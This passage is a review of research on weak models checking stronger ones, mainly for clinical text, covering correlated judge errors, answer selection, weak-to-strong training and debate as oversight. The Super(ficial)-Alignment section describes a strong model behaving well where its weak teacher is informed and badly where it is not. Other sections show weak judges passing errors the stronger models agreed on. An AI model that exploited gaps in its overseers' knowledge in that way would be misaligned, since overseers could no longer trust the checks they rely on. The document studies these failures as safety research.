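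The researchers first split shared error into the part expected from each model's own error rate and the part due to correlation between the models' errors, using the formula from the worked examples on theory. They compared the models' text answers with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When both methods accepted claims equally often, two models accepted the same false claim in their text answers 13.3% of the time. Independent errors would account for 9.3 points of this and correlation for 4.0. For probes, the total was 9.1%, with 5.4 points from independent errors and 3.7 from correlation. Probes shared fewer errors because each was more accurate, while the contribution of correlation hardly changed.

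To find shared errors without labels showing which claims were true, the researchers paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that unlabelled verdicts alone cannot distinguish it from agreement on the truth. For example, if a patient does not take warfarin, two models that both misread the hospital note might accept "the patient takes warfarin" and reject "the patient does not take warfarin", leaving no contradiction to reveal the error.

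Contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers, depending on the dataset, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. For probes the range was 5% to 77%. A checker trained to answer consistently contradicts itself less, so a larger share of its remaining errors are flips. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models' text answers agreed on was false. Half of the claims in these pairs are false, so that false share would probably be lower in a clinical draft with few errors.

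### Cheap and expensive judges fail on the same cases

Deferring uncertain cases to a more expensive checker improves accuracy only if that checker is right on cases that the cheaper one gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers compared them with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts that people had graded. One set, HealthBench, contains chatbot replies to health questions.

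The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were often no more accurate. On HealthBench, Jev matched the human verdict in 77.1% of cases, and the three language models matched it in 70.4% to 79.6%.

The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that mostly used graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's confident errors in 86.5% of verdicts, against 47.9% expected. Higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. The overlap was smaller on HealthBench, where the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, against 24.8% expected.

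A system that passed uncertain cases from a decision model to one of the three cheaper language models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. On HealthBench, though, a system with Jev as the first judge matched the best language model at 16% of the cost. The remaining errors are mostly ones the first judge is confident about, so they never reach the second judge, which would usually have repeated them.

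Some of these shared errors may be reasonable verdicts. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The judges also graded lower than people did on most of the graded sets, perhaps because the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Both kinds of model were judging texts written by people or other models, so the study measures the overlap between two checkers. The overlap between a checker and the model that wrote the text may be different.

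Adding more judges helps little for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. People had disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the items, so ambiguous wording may explain some of the shared errors.

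### Choosing a checker from another model family

The usual advice is to use a checker from a different family, or line of models, such as Qwen or Llama. The best support comes from Lu and colleagues, who had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Checking improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the models came from different families. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but not their own. One reason may be that some models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

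Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from pairing models from different families. With one type of probe, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

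Lu and colleagues had models check complete solutions, so a checker could be swayed by reasoning similar to its own. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims, which contained no such reasoning. A clinical checker that reads a generator's explanation is closer to the first situation, and one that compares single claims with a record is closer to the second. A checker from a different model family may therefore help more with medical reasoning than with claim-by-claim checks. However, medical reasoning depends on knowledge, and Lu and colleagues found checking less useful for knowledge questions.

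The correlation formula shows how much accuracy a hospital could give up to use a checker from a different model family. If the generator and a checker from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, then 9.8% of false claims get past both. If a checker from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, it can accept 26% of false claims before the shared errors return to 9.8%. A small model six percentage points worse than the same-family checker would therefore miss as many of the generator's errors, and one fifteen points worse would miss more.

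Models from different companies can also have overlapping training. Perplexity built the Decider on a Qwen model and used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data. A hospital that chose the Decider to check OpenAI's models would therefore get a checker trained partly on labels from the same company's model. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and shared errors on material like that in actual use. For a clinical pipeline, this means collecting real errors from the generator and counting how many each candidate checker accepts.

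## Using a weaker model's verdicts to select answers or train a stronger model

Besides passing or flagging a draft, a checker can choose among several answers from the generator, and developers can use its verdicts as labels for training another model. Both uses have raised accuracy with small checkers, but part of the gain often comes from sources other than the checker's judgment, such as voting, retrieved evidence or the stronger model's existing knowledge.

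### Choosing among several answers

In best-of-N selection, the generator answers the same question N times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The checker scores each answer, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The obvious comparison is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer and needs no checker. A system can also combine the two by adding up the scores of matching answers or by letting only the answers the checker accepts vote.

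Suppose a generator gives five answers about a patient with abdominal pain. Three say appendicitis, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and two say gastroenteritis, with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Majority vote selects appendicitis, but best-of-5 selects gastroenteritis because 0.9 is the highest score. Adding up the scores for each diagnosis favors appendicitis, 1.7 to 1.2. If only answers scoring above 0.5 can vote, appendicitis wins by two votes to one.

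Zheng and colleagues compared these methods using the 8-billion-parameter checker they had trained on planted errors. Three other models of the same size each wrote 64 answers to every question in two medical exam sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. The checker scored each step of the reasoning, and each answer's overall score was its lowest step score.

Weighting the vote by these scores improved accuracy over the plain vote in all six combinations of generator and exam, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Only the largest gain was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Best-of-64 did worse than the plain vote in five of the six combinations, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.1%.

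Best-of-N can do badly because one overrated answer can decide the result. If the checker gives a near-perfect score to one wrong answer in 20, and 20 of the 64 answers to a question are wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one wrong answer gets such a score. That answer then only has to outscore the correct ones. In a weighted vote, it would also have to outweigh all the answers that disagree with it.

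### A checker that searches before it judges

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its checker, Med-TIV, reads the question and the generator's reasoning, writes a search query, and receives passages from medical textbooks and research abstracts. It can search again as often as needed before judging whether the reasoning contains an error.

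The researchers trained the checker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the known label for a chain of reasoning. They left out chains on which all eight of the checker's attempts earned the same reward, because these were too easy or too hard for it to learn from. The main version started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

With Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) generating up to 32 answers per question, accuracy on MedQA rose from 61.0% for a single attempt to 75.3%, and accuracy on the harder MedXpertQA rose from 12.2% to 16.0%. The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of 23.5% and 32.0%.

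The checker was not the weaker model in this pairing. Llama 3.1 scored 70.9% on MedQA before any of this training, ten points more than the generator. The paper also tried two better generators, and these results say more about weaker checkers:

| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Vote among accepted answers | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61.0% | 66.4% | 72.4% | 75.3% | 8.9 points |
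| AlphaMed, 7 billion | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 75.7% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.2% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 0.7 points |

Only one generator, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, clearly outperformed the checker's base model, by about two points. With that generator, the checker raised accuracy 0.7 points above what voting achieved, or nine of the exam's 1,273 questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this case as a light checker guiding a much larger model and report a relative gain of 3.8%, but most of that gain came from voting.

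All three generators ended up between 75% and 76%, although they started 12 points apart. One explanation is that selection brings a generator up to roughly the level the checker could reach itself. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, a majority vote among 64 answers from the checker's base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.1% on MedQA without a checker. The prompts and the number of answers differed, but a hospital might have done as well by using the base model and taking a vote.

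The search tool added only about one percentage point. In a separate comparison with the smaller Qwen2.5, a checker trained without the tool reached 69.6%, and one trained with it reached 70.5%. With AlphaMed, the figures were 76.1% and 77.1%. This suggests that the gain came more from the checker's trained judgment than from the passages it retrieved. The paper credits most of the gain to training, but it measures the gain relative to a single answer, so some of it probably comes from voting.

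Training a checker does not always make it useful for selecting answers. In the same study, an earlier medical checker, MedS³, reached 64.9% on MedQA, below the plain vote.

### Separating the check from the evidence

In other systems, retrieval may account for much more of the gain. Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues (2025), in *VeReaFine*, built a pipeline in which an 8-billion-parameter medical model, MedReason, works with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as generator. It has four steps:

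1. A search program finds ten passages for the question, and MedReason keeps the relevant ones.
2. If these are not enough to answer the question, MedReason writes a new query for the missing evidence. There are up to three rounds of this.
3. Qwen2.5 writes an answer from the passages that MedReason kept.
4. MedReason marks each claim in the answer as supported or unsupported, and Qwen2.5 revises the answer if any claim is unsupported.

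Only the last step is a check in the sense used here. The researchers tested the pipeline on 500 medical questions with free-text answers. Their main measure is the 75th percentile of a recall score, meaning the score that a quarter of the responses met or exceeded. Recall reflects how much of the reference answer a response covers.

| Type of question | Qwen2.5 alone | Qwen2.5 in VeReaFine | M1, a medical model with 32 billion parameters |
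|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.168 | 0.269 | 0.338 |
| Explain why a given answer is wrong | 0.358 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.396 |
| Find the fault in a chain of reasoning | 0.387 | 0.475 | 0.387 |

The pipeline brought a small generator close to a model more than four times its size, and past it on two types of question. But Qwen2.5 alone had no passages to read, so the results don't show how much the checker contributed. The improvement might have been almost as large with retrieval alone. The competition allowed only three entries, so Phasook and colleagues could not enter a version with retrieval and no checker, and they name this comparison as future work.

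They also argue that extra rounds of checking and revision cannot make an answer less factual. They assume that the checker's corrections do no harm on balance. That assumption failed for Jin and colleagues' medical image models, whose average accuracy fell over five rounds of revision.

*MedTrust-RAG* (2025) compares its method with the strongest standard retrieval method, the kind of baseline that VeReaFine lacks. Its method alternates retrieval with checks on the evidence. Average accuracy on three sets of medical exam questions was 2.7 percentage points higher than the baseline with Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 points higher with Qwen3 8B. The method also trains the answering model to avoid unsupported reasoning, so the checks account for only part of these gains.

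None of these accuracy figures gives a false acceptance rate. A checker that selects answers only has to rank the answers to one question well, and it still returns one of them if all 32 are wrong. Flagging a draft requires the checker to decide whether that draft is good enough, with nothing to compare it with.

Using a checker to select answers also makes it less useful for catching errors afterward. When best-of-N returns a wrong answer, the checker has already scored that answer above every alternative, so running the same checker again before a clinician reads the answer would add very little protection.

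### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed weak-to-strong training in 2023 to study a problem they expected in the future: people may have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. In the experiments, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, follow the same set-up:

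1. The researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. The teacher labels new examples, mistakes included. A large model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning what the large model could achieve with good supervision.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

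(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's accuracy. A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if all its labels had been correct. The value is negative if the student is worse than the teacher.

In one test by Lang and colleagues, the model sees a science question and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct, so the student is learning to check answers. The teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 83.8%. The student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 88.1% after training on the teacher's labels. The ceiling was 93.4%, so the student recovered 45% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling (4.3 of 9.6 percentage points).

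The measure can hide large differences in accuracy. The same student recovered 46% of the gap when its teacher was the much older GPT-2, which scored 64.7%. But it got 22.1% of the questions wrong, compared with 11.9% with the better teacher.

A student can outperform its teacher because it already knows much of the material from its original training, and the labels mainly show it which task to perform. Scattered mistakes in the labels do little damage, since most similar examples are labeled correctly and the student learns the general pattern. But if the teacher is wrong about a whole category, such as every question on one class of drugs, the student may learn the error.

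Lang and colleagues tried to avoid harmful labels by ignoring the teacher's label where the student was probably more accurate. They trained the student, the larger model, to estimate the probability that it could answer a given question. If the estimate was above 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

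On the science questions, this raised the share of the gap recovered from 45% to 71%. Across three sets of questions and two teachers, the method recovered between 15% and 71%, compared with 4% to 46% for ordinary weak-to-strong training. The method needs another set of questions with correct answers, from which the model learns to estimate whether it can answer a question.

The paper's three examples of low estimates are all false answers that closely resemble the true one, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Three examples prove little, but a checker's judgment matters most in cases like these.

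Label quality also matters when the student is a medical checker. Zheng and colleagues trained their checker once on labels that physicians had reviewed and once on unreviewed, automatically produced labels. Without the review, the checker caught 70.1% of wrong steps instead of 76.7% and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of error-free chains instead of 2.1%.

### Limits that more labels do not remove

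If the teacher's mistakes were random, more labels would eventually compensate for them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that more labels are not enough in one mathematical model of the problem. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of several ways of answering. Preparing the model for a new task changes how often it uses each one, and the weak labels are supposed to indicate which one the task requires.

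One method is label refinement, in which the stronger model sees some of the weaker model's labelled examples and then writes its own label for each new question. If the examples lead it to the right way of answering 90% of the time, the other 10% of its labels come from a wrong way of answering, and relabelling more questions does not reduce that share. Training the stronger model directly on the weaker model's labels has a similar limit, because it learns the weaker model's bias.

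Somerstep and colleagues also construct a procedure that would reach the right answer with enough data, but they say it may not be practical for real tasks. Other theorists have proved that training directly on weak labels can succeed under different assumptions. It is not yet known which assumptions fit clinical text. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the weaker models' solutions did not improve its reasoning.

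Weak labels become even less reliable when the teacher works on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong student trained on those labels was less accurate than its teacher. They compare this to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

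The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers. The student trains first on examples that all the teachers label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each teacher. In most cases, it gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without being told which one that was.

For text classification, Jeon and colleagues report a 57% improvement over the best competing method. In one of their text tests, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on Indian medical exams and then labelled American exam questions. Those labels were used to train models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The labels concern exam answers, which are still somewhat different from errors in a patient's notes.

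### Errors where the teacher is ignorant

A student's average accuracy does not show where its remaining errors are. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) examine the possibility that a strong model behaves well on everything its weak teacher understands and badly on the rest. In their example, training gives the strong model evidence that its teacher does not know about amphetamine. The strong model then behaves badly when the subject is methamphetamine, a similar drug that the teacher doesn't know about either.

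In the experiments, a strong model learns from a weak model's labels to prefer harmless replies. The training also includes a conflicting goal, either by directly rewarding harmful choices or by adding examples of helpfulness. The strong model then gets some choices wrong that it would have gotten right without the conflict. The "deception score" is the share of these new errors that fall on questions whose answers the strong model knows and the weak model does not. A model counts as knowing an answer if its confidence in the right choice meets a threshold, usually 75%.

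If the conflict causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 30%. Yang and colleagues found errors of this kind in almost all their experiments, and the score rose as the capability gap widened. Training an intermediate model first and then using it to teach the strong one only partly reduced the problem.

The word "deception" implies intent, which the score doesn't measure. When the teacher can't answer a question, its labels are close to guesses, so they push the student only weakly towards the right choice. A competing goal can then have more influence on the student's answers without any intent to deceive. The score also doesn't adjust for how many questions only the strong model can answer. That number grows with the capability gap, which could explain some of the rise in the score.

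Training a model to satisfy a weaker checker can make its output worse without any intent to deceive. Suppose a developer trains a note-writing model to be brief and to satisfy a small checker. If the checker detects a missing allergy warning but not a missing warning about kidney function, the model is more likely to drop the kidney warning. The notes would get shorter and still pass the check.

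### A test in cell biology

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest biomedical experiment with a checker trained on imperfect labels. The experiment is in cell biology and involves no patients. Its questions are about whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another in a particular type of cell, and in which direction.

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, and two kinds of teacher then labelled each step. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judged the step given the correct final answer. Smaller models continued the reasoning from that step several times, and the step counted as right if at least half of the continuations reached the correct answer. A majority vote among the teachers set the final label, and a new checker with 4 billion parameters was trained on these labels.

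The researchers used the checker to choose the best of eight answers and measured success with the F1 score:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One answer | 55.1% |
| Majority vote | 57.8% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the 32-billion-parameter judge | 50.7% |
| Best of eight, chosen by the trained checker | 68.5% |

The small checker was far better at choosing answers than the large model that had helped to label its training data. Chan and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a student can outperform its teacher. However, "weak" here refers to errors in the labels rather than model size, since one of the teachers has eight times as many parameters as the student. The teachers also had the correct final answers when they labelled the steps, while the judge presumably did not have them when choosing between new answers.

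Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one barely changed the result (68.6%), which is consistent with the correct answers mattering more than the teacher's ability. A hospital could use this method where it has outcomes to learn from, such as confirmed diagnoses, but a passage in a discharge summary often has no such answer.

Selecting the labels made training more efficient. The researchers measured how much the teachers agreed on each step and on the 20 most similar steps, then chose a balanced mixture of reliable and doubtful ones. On a cell type it had not seen in training, the checker reached an F1 of about 64.5% when trained on 100,000 chains chosen this way, compared with 64.0% when trained on all 351,000.

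On a different task, linking genetic variants to diseases, checkers trained on the smaller sets were 84.1% to 84.5% accurate, compared with 83.5% for those trained on the full set and 82.8% for a majority vote. At least one candidate answer was right for 95.9% of the questions, so the checkers often failed to choose a right answer when one was available.

### Why a useful teacher can be a poor checker

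When a stronger model is trained on a weak model's labels, the mistakes are spread over thousands of examples, and the stronger model can correct many of them using what it already knows. But when the weak model checks a single draft at the time of use, there are no similar examples to outweigh an error it misses.

On the science questions described above, the student was wrong on 119 of every 1,000 questions and its teacher on 162. Suppose the teacher checks the student by answering each question itself and flagging every disagreement. If both are wrong on 80 questions, the teacher catches 39 of the student's errors and raises 82 false alarms. If both are wrong on 40, it catches 79 errors and raises 122 false alarms.

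Because these are yes/no questions, exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree. False alarms therefore outnumber the errors caught by 43, the difference between the two models' error counts, however many errors they share. A system that accepted the teacher's answer at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 88.1% to 83.8%. The flags could still help a clinician who looks up each one, and a checker with access to the patient's record could do better than one that relies on its own answer, but the success of the training doesn't demonstrate either benefit.

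Training a stronger model on a weaker model's verdicts can make the weaker model less effective as a later check. The training does not correct errors that the weaker model approves, and it may introduce new ones. The stronger model's remaining errors are then more likely to pass the same check. A developer who trains a model this way therefore needs a different check before its drafts reach a clinician.

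## Debate and critique as help for a weaker judge

A small checker may pass a strong generator's error because it cannot find anything wrong with the text, but a stronger model could point out the problem. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, either a person or a model. They reasoned that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one, so a judge who could not solve the problem alone might still tell which side was right.

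Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. The judge can often ask the consultant questions. In most experiments the researchers assign the answer the consultant defends, and half the time it is the wrong one. A clinical checker that reads the generator's explanation along with its answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws this comparison for a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

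### Group discussion among equal models

Medical papers also use "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question to reach a better answer together. *Model confrontation and collaboration* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, *Cell Reports Medicine*, January 2026) describes a system in which different language models criticise one another's reasoning and revise their own over several rounds. The system averaged 92.6% on MedQA and 84.8% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. In simulated diagnostic conversations, its first choice of diagnosis was right 80% of the time. Lu and Su, in *Dialectic-Med*, likewise have one model propose a diagnosis and another oppose it, to stop models from inventing details in medical images that support their first guess.

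The 92.6% measures how well a group of models answers exam questions. The whole group is a generator in the terms used here, and its score doesn't show whether a weaker model could catch the remaining errors.

### When the judge can read the source

Early debate experiments often hid the source text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people answer questions about a story they could not see, while the debaters could quote from it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. With AI debaters, debate's advantage disappeared (78% for debate, 80% for consultancy). The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as much as people did, and 35% of what they quoted had already been quoted. AI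 consultants were also less convincing than people when they argued for a wrong answer, which made consultancy less harmful.

Hiding the story from the judge removes information that a good quotation can supply. A clinical checker that sees the draft but not the patient's record has the same problem, and the simplest remedy is to give it the record. Quotations might still help when the record is too long for a small model to search well, because a critic could pick out the decisive note, much as retrieving more facts helped the judge in *VeriFact*.

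*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and college-level knowledge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. It clearly beat the judge working alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. A judge that could read the article did at least as well without a debate. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

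The researchers acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants defend a wrong answer. For a hospital, it is more useful to compare debate with the judge alone, because the judge alone is cheaper.

They also tested versions in which the model chose which answer to defend, as a generator does when it explains its own draft. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge accepted wrong choices much less often and right choices slightly less often.

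### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when a critic helps a judge that already has all the information. In their version of debate, a strong model solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting separately as a critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its own solution without a critic. The model never has to argue for an answer it considers wrong, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in most earlier studies.

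The test used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. The correct results were known, so the researchers could score the judges' verdicts, using the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The last column of the table shows how often the judges had checked the solution themselves, based on a review of their correct verdicts.

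| Task | Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5, 122 billion (73.7%) | Qwen3.5, 35 billion (65.2%) | 14.0 points; 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% / 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss, 120 billion (67.7%) | gpt-oss, 20 billion (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% / 31% |
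| Code | Qwen3.5, 35 billion (65.2%) | Qwen3, 4 billion (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% / 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |

In the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the rate of false acceptances, the error that matters most in a clinical check, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The false alarm rate stayed about the same.

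The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited. On code, the larger Qwen pair had a gap of 8.5 points and gained, while the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap (8.7 points) and did not. The pair with the 4-billion-parameter judge had a wider gap (13.2 points) and did not gain either.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference with two conditions. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge (slightly worse for gpt-oss and 0.7 points better for the small Qwen). The strong model was the better solver in every pair, so solving ability alone was not enough to produce a gain.

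The other condition is that the judge must test the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The gpt-oss judge usually did its own checking when it had only the proposer's argument, but once a critic was added, it did so in fewer than a third of its correct verdicts. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead. The judges in the three successful pairs kept doing their own checking when there was a critic.

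There were only five pairs, and the same two failed both conditions. So the results can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a careful judge gains anything from a mediocre critic.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On code, a second independent consultant did not give the same benefit as the critic, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. A pipeline could therefore use one answer, one critique and one verdict.

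This check is still not cheap to run, because the critic is as large as the generator. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A hospital that already pays for the critic could therefore use the critic's verdict directly and not pay for a judge. Debate researchers keep the judge because they want to supervise strong models they do not trust. In a clinical pipeline, the judge would need another justification, such as catching objections that don't match the record.

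### A dosing question

Suppose a large model drafts a treatment plan for an 82-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a blood clot in her leg. It prescribes 60 mg of the blood thinner enoxaparin twice a day, the usual 1 mg per kilogram. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.6 mg/dL. A small judge model confirms the drug, the weight and the multiplication, and approves the draft.

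A critic might object that her kidneys remove the drug too slowly for this dose. For a woman, a standard estimate of kidney function in millilitres per minute is

0.85 × (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

Here that is 0.85 × 58 × 60 / (72 × 1.6), or about 26. Below 30, the recommended treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram once a day, so the draft prescribes twice as much as it should. The judge can now look up the age, weight and creatinine in the record, repeat the calculation and compare the dose with the drug's label, instead of having to decide whether the plan is safe in general. A model that would not have thought to check kidney function may still be able to do all of this.

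The critic is no help unless it recognises unsafe doses better than the judge does. If the same model wrote the draft, it may overlook the kidneys again and approve the plan. The judge would then have two endorsements of the same error and even less reason to flag it. In the code and logic tests, critics approved wrong solutions more often than they invented objections.

The other condition fails if the judge accepts the objection without checking it. Suppose the creatinine of 1.6 was measured on the day of admission and this morning's result is 1.0. The estimate is then about 41, so the original dose is correct. A judge that looks up the latest result can dismiss the objection, but one that only summarises the critic's argument will raise a false alarm.

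The cut-off of 30 is harder to check because it isn't in the patient's record. Without the drug label, the judge must rely on its own medical knowledge or trust the critic. A pipeline that adds a critic should therefore give the judge the critic's references. For this error, an ordinary dosing calculator would be cheaper and more dependable than either model. A critic would be more valuable for problems that nobody has written a rule for, but a small judge would then find its objections harder to test.

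### Letting the stronger models settle the disagreement

A system can have the stronger models try to agree before a weak judge decides, instead of asking the judge to choose between two arguments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on graduate-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In each round, the models identified the point behind their disagreement, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then read the discussion and answered the question.

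The judges, GPT-4o mini and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reached these average accuracies:

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |

A judge choosing at random between the two models' answers would score 50%, so the debates gave these weak judges almost no help.

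How disagreement resolution compared with debate depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two groups of stronger judges. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict, while weaker ones find it easier to verify an agreement.

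However, the weak judges did little checking. GPT-4o mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the stronger models agreed on the right one. GPT-4o and Claude settled on a wrong answer in roughly four of ten cases, which the paper calls an "agreement trap". For this pair, accuracy was higher with separate arguments (59.3%) than with the discussion (56.5%). Across both pairs, using the more accurate model's first answer without a judge would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than the discussion did.

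A clinical checker that behaved this way would accept any error that the stronger models agreed on. One of the three question sets, SuperGPQA, draws partly on MedQA, but the results pool medicine with many other subjects.

### Debates about health claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest health-related test. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against research articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. GPT-4o argued for or against each claim and could cite the relevant sources.

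As a judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was right 70.7% of the time after a debate and about 52% after a consultancy. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would score about 50%, because half of the consultants argued for the wrong side. The 19-point gap therefore shows how badly one-sided advice can mislead a small judge, not how much debate adds to what the judge could do alone. GPT-4o, a larger model, did no better as a judge of the same debates, at 69.8%.

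The 68 human participants gave a verdict both before and after hearing the arguments. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In the 140 sessions where the participant began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the participant still had the right answer at the end only 49.3% of the time.

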